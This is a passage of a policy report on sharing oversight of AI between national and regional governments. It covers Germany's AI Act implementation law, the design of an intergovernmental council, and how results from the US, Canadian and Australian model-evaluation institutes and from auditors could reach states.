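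They argued that Germany has too few AI specialists to staff a federal authority and sixteen sets of Land authorities. The federal government had itself used this argument in the memorandum to its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the bill that became KI-MIG, to explain why it would not divide the chamber's work among several federal bodies. It said these bodies would compete for scarce staff and each build up the same skills, which it called inefficient.

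The Länder also feared that their authorities would reach different conclusions about the same system. In tax administration, for example, one Land develops a program and all of them use it, so up to sixteen authorities could assess identical code. If fifteen approved it and one did not, tax offices would no longer work the same way across the country. The government accepted that conflicting assessments could create legal uncertainty, and that delays in agreeing on them could hamper the police.

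The Bundesrat made several proposals for dealing with these problems, but none of those below became part of the act.

| Bundesrat's proposal | Federal government's reply |
|---|---|
| Let the Bundesnetzagentur supervise AI in regulated products | No, because one authority should assess a product together with its AI |
| Let the Länder transfer supervision of their public bodies to a federal agency by treaty | Under examination |
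| Let one Land's assessment of shared tax software count in all the others | Under examination |
| Have the coordination centre study a binding system in which one authority tests for all | No, because the centre cannot decide for Land authorities |
| Give the Länder a year to prepare for supervising their public bodies | No, because the Bundesnetzagentur would have to supervise those bodies in the meantime |

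After the Bundestag passed the bill on 11 June, the Bundesrat's digital committee tried again to change it. In its recommendation of 26 June, included in *Empfehlungen der Ausschüsse* (2026), it called for the bill to go to the mediation committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate changes. It repeated the concerns about scarce specialists, diverging decisions and duplicate structures, and asked for a fundamental revision. Although the recommendation was worded as the position of the whole Bundesrat, it was only the committee's view. The attempt to call the mediation committee failed, and KI-MIG became law on 22 July with the disputed paragraphs intact. Even a successful attempt might have changed little, since the act did not need the Bundesrat's consent and the Bundestag could have overridden an objection.

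The Bundestag had tried to partly accommodate the Länder. Its accompanying resolution (Bundestag, 2026) called for capable, efficient and uniform market surveillance and for continued work towards a "one-stop shop" within Germany's federal system. Its digital committee will discuss progress every six months with officials, companies, researchers and civil society groups. But the resolution gave the Länder no money and no way to hand over their tasks.

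### What the constitution allows

Under the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, the Länder by default carry out national laws as their own responsibility (Article 83), and the federal government mostly checks that they act lawfully. For certain subjects, including some taxes, the Länder must also follow federal instructions (Article 85). In other areas the federation can carry out the law itself, and Article 87(3) lets it create a national agency for any subject on which it may legislate. The Bundesnetzagentur can therefore supervise a company in Munich without involving Bavaria.

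The federal government and the Länder may not normally merge their administrations. Under this ban on mixed administration, each must carry out its tasks with its own staff and make its own decisions, so that citizens know whom to hold responsible. In 2007 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against job centres run jointly by the federal employment agency and local governments. Parliament had to amend the Basic Law in 2010 to keep them.

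The Bundesregierung relied on this ban when it said the coordination centre may advise a Land authority but not decide for it. It also had serious constitutional doubts about letting a federal agency supervise AI in a Land's own public bodies, even for twelve months. This is a respectable argument, since such an agency could tell a Land's police or schools to stop using a system. The Bundesrat's committee thought Article 87(3) or a treaty might still allow such supervision, and the earlier opinion suggested a constitutional amendment. An amendment would be the safest of the three in court, but it needs two-thirds of the votes in both chambers.

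The government refused to centralise the supervision of regulated products for practical reasons. The AI Act lets member states appoint a different authority for these products, and the government raised no constitutional objection to doing so. But judging the risk of AI in a surgical robot requires understanding the robot, and manufacturers prefer to deal with the office they already know. These are good reasons to keep the existing authorities, provided that they can get AI expertise from the centre when they need it.

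The government's explanation for not creating a single authority for all AI systems is less convincing. In the memorandum, the government said mainly that there was no time to do so before the Union's deadline of 2 August 2025. But it sent the bill to the Bundestag on 9 March 2026, seven months after that deadline.

On the day KI-MIG took effect, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced that the Länder may delegate supervision to it. Section 2 contains no clause allowing this, so a Land would need another legal basis. It would be simpler for the Länder to share the work among themselves. They already have a joint office in Munich for product safety, and could similarly agree that one Land's authority will assess a system for all of them. The federal government said it had not fully examined whether such assessments could be binding, and that this depends mainly on Land law.

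### Staff and money

The bill's memorandum estimates that the Bundesnetzagentur needs 43 posts for its work under the act, including about ten for support services such as personnel and IT. Three other federal bodies would need another 26 in total, half of them at the Federal Office for Information Security. The bill's summary gives a sum of money for the Länder but no number of posts.

| | Federation | Länder and municipalities | Total |
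|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost each year | €15.9 million | €33.1 million | €49.0 million |
| One-off cost | €4.05 million | €28,000 | €4.08 million |

On these figures, the Länder and municipalities bear about two-thirds of the yearly cost. The one-off estimate works out at €1,750 per Land, which is hard to believe because several Länder may have to create an authority for public bodies.

The Bundesrat said that the figure did not reflect reality and that the surveys behind the estimates had left too little time for sound answers. The final bill, which came after those surveys, was also the first version to include supervision of public bodies. The Bundesregierung defended the estimates by pointing out that the Länder it had surveyed account for 76.5% of all Land market surveillance. The surveys therefore cover existing work well, but they are weak evidence of the cost of a task that no Land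 has done before.

The Länder wanted the federation to pay, arguing that whoever causes a cost should bear it. The federal government answered that under Article 104a of the Basic Law each level pays for its own tasks, and that these duties come from Union law. The Länder therefore have to fund work they had asked someone else to do. They may also have to pay for advice. If a public body wants the Bundesnetzagentur to determine whether a particular system is high-risk, its ministry must first sign an agreement to cover the agency's costs.

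The act requires a first evaluation of the whole structure within 18 months, by the end of January 2028, and a fuller one within three years. The Omnibus has made the first evaluation much less useful, because the duties for high-risk systems in schools and police forces now start less than two months before it is due. The government could still use it to find out which Länder have appointed an authority and how many people each authority employs. Evidence on whether the authorities' decisions diverge will not be available until the second evaluation.

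### One school system, three supervisors

Suppose a company in Berlin sells public schools in Hesse and Saxony an essay-marking tool that runs on an American developer's frontier model. The tool is high-risk because it evaluates what pupils have learned, a use listed in Annex III. In March 2028 a parent in Hesse complains that the tool gives lower marks to pupils whose first language is not German.

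1. **Complaint.** The parent writes to the Bundesnetzagentur. It keeps the questions about the company, forwards those about the school to Hesse's authority, and tells the parent that it has done so.
2. **School.** Hesse's authority checks whether the school followed the company's instructions and whether a teacher reviewed the marks. Before acting, it must normally hear from the body that oversees the school. It can require the school to stop using the tool but cannot fine it, because KI-MIG exempts public bodies from fines.
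3. **Company.** The Bundesnetzagentur examines how the company tested the tool, and can run its own tests through a remote connection. Suppose it suspects that the bias comes from the model, but the developer will not hand over the relevant information. It can then use Article 75 to ask the AI Office.
4. **Model.** The AI Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant, and can demand documents from the developer. It probably cannot order the developer to remove the bias, because unfair school marks are unlikely to count as a systemic risk.
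5. **Remedy.** The company has to correct the tool or take it off the market, even though the fault began in someone else's model. That is reasonable, since the company chose the model and should have tested it on pupils' essays.

An order against the company would protect pupils in both Länder, but a decision about how schools use the tool would not, because Saxony's authority can reach its own view. The coordination centre could circulate Hesse's findings and put the case before the federal-Länder committee, but Saxony would not have to follow those findings.

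KI-MIG does not specify who supervises a private company whose customer is a public school. The steps above follow the most natural reading, that selling the tool and using it are separate acts with separate supervisors. The result also depends on who supplies the tool.

| Supplier of the tool | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the tool | Who supervises its use in a public school |
|---|---|---|---|
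| An independent company | AI Office | Bundesnetzagentur | Land authority |
| The model's own developer | AI Office | AI Office | Land authority |
| A Land education ministry, using another developer's model | AI Office | Land authority | Land authority |

A more dangerous fault would involve the AI Office sooner. If pupils found that the tool would explain how to make a nerve agent, the model might pose a systemic risk, and the Office could test it and tell the developer to fix it. Hesse's authority could ask for this directly under Article 88, which lets market surveillance authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over models. The Commission can decline, and Hesse would then have to decide, without a test of the model, what its schools should do.

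## Setting up an intergovernmental council

An intergovernmental council is a standing body in which national and state governments agree on common positions or actions. For frontier AI, it could choose which tests a national evaluator runs on the states' behalf and set deadlines for passing on the results. Governments setting one up have to agree on its membership, remit, voting rule, secretariat, budget, publication policy and review date.

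### Membership

Heads of government can commit their whole administrations, but they have little time for any one subject. Australia's National Cabinet consists of the prime minister and the leaders of the six states and two territories. Its meeting on 26 August 2026 covered gender-based violence, gun laws, bird flu and fuel supplies as well as AI, according to its communiqué (National Cabinet, 2026).

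Ministers with a single portfolio know their subject better and can meet more often, but they can also become too protective of it. In *The Joint-Decision Trap*, Scharpf (1988) described how specialist ministries in West Germany allied against finance ministers and budget committees to defend their joint programmes. Officials are the most likely to understand a test result, but they cannot commit money or change policy. A frontier AI council therefore needs ministers to take the decisions and officials, including the national evaluator's staff, to prepare them.

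In the United States, a council with a seat for every state would be slow. The council could instead start with the states that have frontier AI laws and admit others as observers. Similarly, New Zealand takes part in Australia's Data and Digital Ministers Meeting but is not a party to its communiqués.

### Remit

If a council covers many subjects, a state that dislikes a rule on AI might accept it in return for a concession on another subject. If the remit is narrow, outsiders can more easily tell whether the council has done its job. A narrow remit suits frontier AI because governments need to share only a few tasks. The council could choose tests, set deadlines, keep the states' definitions of an incident aligned, and decide what happens when two evaluators disagree.

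None of the councils discussed here coordinates the evaluation of frontier models. Even the European AI Board leaves model testing to the AI Office.

Australia's data and digital ministers have worked on AI since at least June 2024, when they adopted a joint framework for checking their governments' own use of it. The *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2024) sets out five mechanisms that governments should consider when they apply Australia's AI Ethics Principles. A health department could use it to review how it uses a tool that summarises patients' notes, but the framework doesn't cover what the underlying model could do if others used it. In the communiqué announcing the framework, the ministers all committed to "flexibility", which leaves each government free to apply it in its own way (Data and Digital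 Ministers Meeting, 2024).

In February 2026 the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2026) made emerging technologies, including AI, a standing agenda item. It listed digital identity, data sharing and easier access to public services as its priorities for the year. Its September communiqué (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2026) has no AI item, though the ministers may have discussed AI without recording it.

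National Cabinet's August agreement was mainly about the energy, water and land that large data centres use. The communiqué also mentioned conditions "associated with delivering AI training", without explaining them. Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) describes a September paper in which the national government gave some detail. Developers authorised to carry out large-scale training of frontier models in Australia might have to meet minimum safety and security expectations and report incidents to Australian authorities. These duties might not apply to a company that trained its model elsewhere and sold it to Australians.

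Naglie (2026), in *Canada’s AI Coordination Gap*, proposes making an existing council responsible for coordinating AI: the Committee on Internal Trade, on which the federal, provincial and territorial governments all sit under the Canadian Free Trade Agreement. He worries that companies selling AI face different purchasing and privacy rules in each province. The committee's work would include writing common purchasing clauses for high-impact AI and a shared classification of incidents. Naglie concedes that such bodies often "drift into process". To prevent this, he would give the committee an explicit mandate, a public workplan with measurable results, and federal funding that depends on provinces aligning their rules.

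Using an existing committee would save the time of negotiating a new one. But the committee usually deals with trade barriers, and Naglie's proposal concerns AI products in general rather than frontier testing. The shared classification of incidents would be the most useful part of the proposal for frontier AI, because every province could record the same event in the same way.

In late 2025, five associations of US state and local governments and officials responded to the president's December order against state AI laws by calling for an intergovernmental AI working group, according to Route Fifty's *AI preemption ‘top of mind’ for state, local tech leaders* (2026). Doug Robinson, executive director of one of the five, the National Association of State Chief Information Officers, said he would prefer a federal floor that states could build on. The article mentions no role for the group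 in testing frontier models. A working group would be easier to start than a council with formal powers, but also easier to ignore. CAISI and the three states with frontier laws could begin with a practical job, such as the common website for incident reports.

### The voting rule and the joint-decision trap

Under a unanimity rule, no government can bind another against its will, and members have less reason to neglect a decision they all supported. But any member can block a decision or demand concessions for its vote.

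Scharpf described a "joint-decision trap" that can arise when national decisions depend directly on the agreement of member governments, which must be unanimous or nearly so. The least willing member then limits what can be agreed, because it will reject anything it considers worse than having no agreement. The resulting policies tend to be worse than those a single government with the same resources could achieve. The arrangement survives because each member that could help change it would lose something by doing so.

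West Germany's plan for schools fell into this trap. It needed the support of nine of the eleven Land prime ministers, so three could block it even though unanimity wasn't required. Governments that disagreed about education could not accept the ambitious first drafts. Negotiators kept weakening the plan until they abandoned it in 1982, and existing policies continued in the meantime.

The outcome when members fail to agree matters as much as the number of votes required. When a council is new, each government is usually left free to act alone, but once a joint policy exists, it usually continues even if circumstances have changed. In the mid-1970s, for example, West Germany's joint subsidies for industry went mainly to rural areas while unemployment was rising fast in older industrial regions. The Länder could not agree to redirect the money, so the federal government paid for additional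 programmes.

An example shows how the voting rule and the fallback interact. Suppose five governments share an evaluator that tests two frontier models a year, and they are considering raising that number. Each government votes for a proposal if the proposed number is at least as close to its preferred number as the fallback is. The fallback is the number of models that will be tested if the vote fails.

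| Government | Preferred number of tests | Most it would accept if the fallback is two tests | Most it would accept if the fallback is none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 8 | 14 | 16 |
| D | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| E | 12 | 22 | 24 |

With a fallback of two tests, a unanimity rule limits the council to four tests, because A would rather keep two than have five. A two-thirds rule requires four of the five votes, so the other governments can outvote A and agree on as many as ten tests, which is B's limit. Eight tests would be the best compromise because it minimises the total distance from what the five governments want, but only the two-thirds rule allows it.

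Now suppose the testing programme lapses each year unless the council renews it. Even under unanimity, A would accept up to six tests to keep the programme going. An expiry date can therefore make a reluctant member more flexible. It is also risky, because a government that wanted no testing could end the programme by vetoing its renewal.

The others could also pay A to agree. If each test costs $0.5 million and the five governments split the bill equally, going from four tests to eight costs A another $400,000 a year. The other four could cover this by paying $100,000 each. But Scharpf warned that compensation may be impossible when a government fears losing its autonomy rather than its money.

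Changing the formal voting rule may not be enough. West German ministries sought near-unanimity even where the law allowed majority decisions, and Länder that would have gained from voting with the federal government held back until almost all the others agreed. A deadline would help; for example, the national evaluator could choose the tests if the council had not done so within 60 days.

Scharpf thought the joint-decision trap was less likely in unanimous bodies whose members can easily leave, or where the national government can make a separate agreement with each member. The trap does more damage where members have given up the power to act alone, because nobody can then deal with a problem on which the council is deadlocked. States that join a frontier AI council should therefore keep the right to commission their own tests.

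The council could also use different voting thresholds for different decisions. Two members should be enough to request an urgent test, since an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed hazard. A two-thirds majority could choose the regular tests and set common formats for reports. Unanimity makes sense for changes to members' powers or financial contributions.

Governments can make some joint decisions without a common timetable. In February 2026 Australia's digital ministers agreed on technical standards for digital driver licences but let each government decide when to introduce them. A frontier AI council could likewise adopt a standard format for test results and let each government decide when to start using it.

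### How Australia's energy rule changed

Australia's dispute over data centres is a recent test of Scharpf's argument, although it concerned electricity rather than frontier models. RenewEconomy's *Data centres will have "legal obligation" to BYO renewables, says PM* reports that in May 2026 only Queensland refused to support a plan for data centres to offset their electricity demand with new renewable generation. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 15 July that he would legally require such investment. Otago Daily Times' *Australia’s data centre energy rules spark concerns* reports that the Northern Territory joined Queensland in refusing at the energy ministers' next decision.

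| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Position on renewable energy | Who dissented |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Energy ministers | Data centres should fully offset their demand with new renewable generation | Queensland |
| July | Energy ministers | National rules should make the offset mandatory | Queensland and the Northern Territory |
| 26 August | National Cabinet | Mandatory energy standards, with no mention of renewables | Nobody |
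| September | National government, in a consultation paper | Large data centres should fully offset their demand with new renewable generation | No vote |

Queensland's energy minister, David Janetzki, wanted data centres to be free to choose other power sources, including gas, on commercial grounds (RenewEconomy, *Data giant says its happy with renewable mandate*). The day before National Cabinet met, Premier David Crisafulli vowed to fight the plan (The New Daily, *State to defy federal govt on rules for data centres*, 2026).

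The energy ministers had recorded the dissent and gone ahead, but National Cabinet published a text that all nine leaders had agreed to. InDaily Queensland's *States win data centre renewables power play* (2026) reported that the two governments had forced Albanese to back down. Albanese said the leaders had wanted to avoid "eight different systems" and had accommodated the states' differences "in a flexible way". *Nine governments, one rulebook*, a legal briefing by Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), called the new approach "energy-agnostic".

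The agreed text moved towards what the least willing governments would accept, as Scharpf's argument predicts. But this was not a complete joint-decision trap, because the national government may not need the states' consent to legislate. Energy minister Chris Bowen had said it could override them, though Mansour and colleagues doubt this is clear. The September paper then proposed the full renewable offset again for data centres above 100 megawatts, which is hard to reconcile with the August compromise. The bill will show which version prevails. Albanese planned to introduce a draft by the end of 2026 and pass it in early 2027.

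The compromise may still have been sensible, because Queensland owns power stations and the same rule would affect it differently from other states. But the emissions from its coal and gas plants also affect people elsewhere, who had no vote in Queensland.

A reluctant state would have to do much less for frontier model testing than for energy policy. A renewables rule could require Queensland to change its energy policy, but Queensland would not have to do anything if Australia's AI Safety Institute tested a model at Victoria's request. A frontier AI council should therefore find it easier to operate without unanimity.

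### Secretariat and budget

Whoever drafts the council's proposals can influence the result. In the five-government example, a single proposal for ten tests would pass under the two-thirds rule, but a council that voted on one additional test at a time would stop at six, because B would join A in opposing the seventh.

A national department is the easiest place to put the secretariat. Australia's Office of AI, in the prime minister's department, is the main coordinator of consultation on the data-centre laws, according to Mansour and colleagues. An office like this has direct access to the head of government and can bring departments together. But states may not trust it to draft neutral proposals while it works on the national government's bill. A secretariat that rotates between members would be more even-handed, but it would lose experienced staff at every move and need secure computers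 in each new location.

A small permanent office at the national evaluator would work better for a frontier council. The states would choose its deputy head, and it could handle classified results from the start. In Germany, the ban on mixed administration would probably limit a joint office to preparing decisions that each government then makes for itself.

The council could borrow staff from its members, charge them subscriptions or receive national funding. Borrowing staff costs least, but the departments that lend them can call them back when work builds up. Subscriptions give the states a stronger claim to a say in the work, while national funding lets poorer states take part. The council also needs money for tests, since otherwise the national evaluator could agree to the states' requests and never have time for them. At $0.5 million per test, an annual fund of $3 million would pay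 for six.

The joint fund should have a fixed limit. Scharpf argued that joint programmes encourage overspending because each level of government can take the credit while paying only part of the cost. West German Länder kept investing in hospitals where services were already adequate, partly to avoid losing their share of the federal money.

### Publishing decisions

A council can publish only what its members have agreed, or it can also record who disagreed. Publishing only agreed texts makes it easier for a government to give way without embarrassment. But National Cabinet's communiqué did not mention the proposed renewables rule or that Queensland and the Northern Territory had opposed it. The energy ministers named the governments that dissented, so voters could hold those governments responsible.

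For frontier testing, the council should publish its votes, how many tests states requested and how long each test took. It should keep detailed results confidential where they could help an attacker. Publishing these records would also show when no work was being done, as the September communiqué of Australia's digital ministers does for AI.

### The review date

Australia's Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022 gave national agencies a new way to share data with state governments and universities. It had an unusually good procedure for exposing its failure. The Australian Parliament required a review to start within three years and finish within four, and set the act to expire on 1 April 2027 unless Parliament extended it.

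Agencies and data users made only eight agreements in the scheme's first three years, according to IDM's *Sharing Law Under Scrutiny as Government Reveals Minimal Uptake*. In September 2026 the digital ministers noted that no data had been shared under the act.

The Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025) found that the act "has not been effective in achieving its objectives", largely because its rules were complicated and national agencies could refuse any request. The act also denied states equal standing in decisions about sharing. The independent reviewer, Stephen King, recommended that agencies normally agree to share, and refuse only for limited reasons that someone else could review. He would let the act expire unless his three most important recommendations were adopted.

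The government tabled his report in Parliament on 3 March 2026 (Maddocks, *To share or not to share, DAT is the question*, 2026). The review put the failure on the public record more than a year before the expiry date, though it did not repair the act.

A frontier council could fail in the same way if the national evaluator were free to refuse every state's request. The council's founding agreement should require the evaluator to share results within a fixed period, such as 30 days, unless it gives a written reason from an agreed list. A state should be able to ask an independent official with the right clearance to review a refusal.

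The first outside review should come after two years, because the models and tests will have changed a great deal by then. The reviewer should record how many usable results reached the states, how long they took and how many requests the evaluator refused. If the governments did not renew the agreement after the review, the council would close, but the evaluator's duty to warn states of an urgent hazard should continue.

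## Building evaluation capacity that several governments can use

Once a council agrees on which tests its members want, it needs someone who can run them. In the United States, CAISI already tests unreleased models from the leading developers, so states mainly need access to its results. They also need a way to check how models perform in the hospitals, schools and other services they regulate, which CAISI's national security tests do not cover. The cheapest option is probably for several states to share a set of private tests.

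### What CAISI tests and what it can demand

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI can test all five developers' models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, NIST reports.

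Other federal agencies contribute through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of specialists that CAISI convenes. Its members can take part in evaluations and give feedback, and the agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments. A weapons scientist can therefore help judge whether a model's answer would be useful to an attacker. The taskforce is for federal agencies, so a state public health laboratory has no equivalent way to suggest a test.

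CAISI cannot compel a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. No statute establishes the centre, so an administration could close it or change its role without asking Congress. Developers still have commercial reasons to cooperate. Nick Patience, an analyst at the Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that the agreements give corporate buyers a form of "political insurance", because a supplier out of favour in Washington is a risk to its customers.

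The federal government has used stronger powers, but CAISI did not control them. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI appears to have tested a model days before Anthropic took it offline, but its findings seem to have had little influence on the decision. The article also notes that documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with their models attribute the discovery of several vulnerabilities to Britain's AI Security Institute but none to CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, since its findings could be secret, but it shows that outsiders have little to judge it by.

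In October the administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. The move could get test results to decision-makers faster, but it would also make it easier for political officials to influence what CAISI tests and who receives the results. States should therefore want written rules for sharing results, so that their access does not depend on the goodwill of whoever holds these posts.

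### The voluntary framework of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June created a separate route for testing, mainly concerned with cyberattacks. The text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out the following steps:

1. Federal agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
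3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

All of this is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out using the framework to create a compulsory licence. Even a developer that takes part may give the government much less than 30 days.

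The order mentions state and local authorities only once, in a clause on helping them get cybersecurity tools, which may include covered frontier models. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not mention sharing them with states. A state could therefore receive a covered model to defend its networks without seeing the federal assessment of it.

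CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration finished the framework by early August and arranged to discuss it with industry. The administration had still not published the document on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. But The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because a state that doesn't know the procedure cannot tell which models the federal government has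 tested or whom to ask about them.

### How results could reach the states

CAISI used to publish some of its assessments. In June, officials including Cairncross told it to stop publishing them while the administration carried out the new order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. Internal testing continued. However, NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the halt was not quite complete. CAISI's April assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro also covered a Chinese open-weight model. States can therefore learn least about the unreleased American models, which they cannot test themselves.

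No public agreement gives any state a right to CAISI's results. Sharing them with states is difficult because some findings are classified and others contain developers' trade secrets, which federal employees may not disclose without legal authority. Giving a state official a security clearance solves only the classification problem.

Security clearances for state officials are already fairly routine. Under a federal programme set up in 2010, the Department of Homeland Security coordinates access to classified information for state and local officials, and many states have offices that receive intelligence about terrorism. Each state with a frontier AI law could nominate two or three people to receive classified AI findings in the same way. They would still need an unclassified version to share with, for example, a hospital regulator, because a warning is of little use if its recipient cannot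 explain why a product has to be withdrawn.

CAISI should therefore write up each result as a full report for cleared officials and a short summary for every participating state. To deal with trade secrets, CAISI could include the developer's consent to the summary in its next round of agreements. Developers would probably agree more readily if the summary left out the test questions and the methods that defeated the safeguards.

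A useful summary would give the exact model version, the test date, the tools the model had, whether its safeguards were on, the number of attempts and the success rate. It would also list what the evaluators did not test. In a post about open problems in measurement, NIST observed that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". If a state reads only that a model "passed", it might assume that the model is safe for uses nobody tested.

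States could also copy a federal arrangement. According to NIST, CAISI has agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, to support AI evaluation during procurement. A similar agreement between CAISI and a group of state purchasing offices would need no new power over developers, since buyers can refuse products whose developers won't allow testing.

### The Canadian and Australian institutes

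The Canadian AI Safety Institute, set up in November 2024, is part of the national industry department. It works with the National Research Council and with CIFAR, a research organisation that coordinates three AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Those institutes also receive provincial money, which gives Alberta, Quebec and Ontario close links with many of the relevant researchers. But this funding does not give a provincial health ministry the right to see test results, and the Canadian AI Safety Institute has no statutory power to demand a model from a developer.

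Australia's AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2025, is also part of the national industry department. Its job is to test and monitor advanced AI and to advise government, including existing regulators. Like the Canadian institute, it depends on cooperation from developers, most of which are based abroad. Australia's states have no formal role in its work, although the Data and Digital Ministers Meeting would be a convenient place to agree on one. The Medicare breach showed that even a national agency could take days to involve the institute.

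In 2025, both countries took part in a joint test of AI agents with members of an international network of AI safety institutes. The network's first joint exercise, by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in 2024, showed that small differences in how each one set up a test could affect the scores. States sharing a test would have the same problem, so they need to agree on the settings, the number of attempts and the scoring as well as the questions.

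### Four ways to share evaluation capacity

A group of states could receive findings from the national evaluator, run a common test set, rely on private auditors, or open regional offices that test to a national standard.

| Design | Access to models | Cost to each state | Independence | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National evaluator passes findings to states | Best, often before release and without safeguards | Low | Free of developers' money but exposed to national politics | Recipients need clearances or unclassified summaries |
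| States run a common test set | Usually only models and products on sale | Low once the tests exist | Good if the states control the tests and the scoring | The questions have to stay private |
| Independent verification organisations audit developers | Whatever the law or contract guarantees | Low if developers pay | Weak if developers choose and pay the auditor | Private staff see trade secrets and need clearances for classified tests |
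| Regional offices test to a national standard | Products on sale, and more if the law requires it | High, because each office needs evaluators | Free of developers' money but bound by the national standard | Many people may see the tests |

Sharing the national evaluator's findings with states works well for questions about weapons and cyberattacks, where access and secret information matter most. But the evaluator works on the national government's questions rather than the states'. CAISI, for example, concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, so a state school board would learn little from it about tutoring software.

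A common test set lets states choose the questions, which the national evaluator and private companies can help write. In October, Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark should help government agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST also has a new AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on exclusive data in selected areas. States could ask for the next area to be one they regulate, such as medical advice.

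Test questions are hard to keep private when many governments hold them. If fifty states each keep a copy of a test set, and each copy independently has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With one copy on a secure server, it is 2%. States should therefore test products through a connection to that server and receive only the scores and the answers they need to review. The developer could still record the questions when its model receives them, so the contract should forbid this and the states should replace some of the questions every year.

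China uses provincial offices to help register generative AI services. The rules cover chatbots and similar services that are open to the public and could influence opinion, rather than frontier models as such. A company assesses its service against a national standard, then applies to its provincial cyberspace office. That office reviews the application and may test the service, then sends the application to the national Cyberspace Administration for a decision. A company whose product only calls a registered model can usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial office. The national body had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and provincial offices completed 105 of the simpler registrations that year.

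The division between models and products is worth copying, because a local office then doesn't have to retest a model for every app built on it. The test itself would work badly elsewhere. The 2024 version of the standard required a company to keep at least 2,000 test questions and check the answers to a random sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of those answers had to be acceptable. Much of what the test enforces is political censorship. Even for legitimate purposes, a rule that allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 is far too weak for hazards such as help with a pathogen, where one useful answer could be enough to cause harm. A fixed list of questions also reveals little about agents, which do damage through a series of actions.

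In the United States, Congress would need the states' consent to set up such offices within state governments. It could use federal regional offices instead, but their staff would know less about local services. Both options require evaluators in many places, and even CAISI has trouble keeping staff. Regional offices make sense for checking how a hospital uses a model that has already been tested, because this requires a clinician with a checklist more than a team of cyber specialists.

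### What the audit laws and bills would provide

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government licenses or approves to audit AI developers. It can go beyond testing a finished model and examine how the developer works. An auditor might compare a developer's published safety framework with its internal records and find that staff skipped a promised test before a release.

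Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028, and the developer pays for the audit. A serious audit would require access to unpublished test results, incident logs and records of release decisions. Regulators in other states may not see the findings unless their purchasing rules require a copy.

In California, two bills from 2025 would have let private bodies certify AI models and applications (SB 813) and created a register of AI auditors (AB 1405). Neither was limited to frontier models. The table compares their 2025 versions with the two federal proposals.

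| Proposal | Who approves the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor examines | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | State attorney general | Developers that choose to seek certification | Whatever the certifier's approved plan requires, including risks after release | The developer gets the decision; the attorney general and legislature get a general annual report |
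| California AB 1405 | Auditors enrol with a state agency, which does not vouch for their skill | The audited company, in the usual case | Depends on the law or contract behind the audit | The audited company |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | CAISI licenses and oversees verification organisations | The developer | The developer's models and safety practices | The developer, which may reject the recommendations |
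| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The developer chooses its annual auditor; ongoing assessors need a licence | The developer | Management of catastrophic risk | State attorneys general who join the scheme, among others |

SB 813 offered developers an incentive to have their models certified but did not require it. If a certified model injured someone, a court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This could attract developers that would never volunteer for an ordinary audit. But it would also give them a reason to seek the most lenient certifier, and a bad certificate would harm the people the scheme is supposed to protect. The attorney general could withdraw a certifier's approval, but perhaps only after people had been harmed.

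The more modest AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and given people a place to report an auditor's misconduct. Registration would help a state find auditors, but it is a poor substitute for testing their competence. To get a licence, an auditor should have to find faults that the government has planted in a trial system.

The Great American AI Act draft would make CAISI something close to a regulator of auditors. Transformer reports that the draft would also move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. A national licence would concentrate the risk of political pressure, because an administration that disliked a critical auditor could threaten its licence. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring published reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal.

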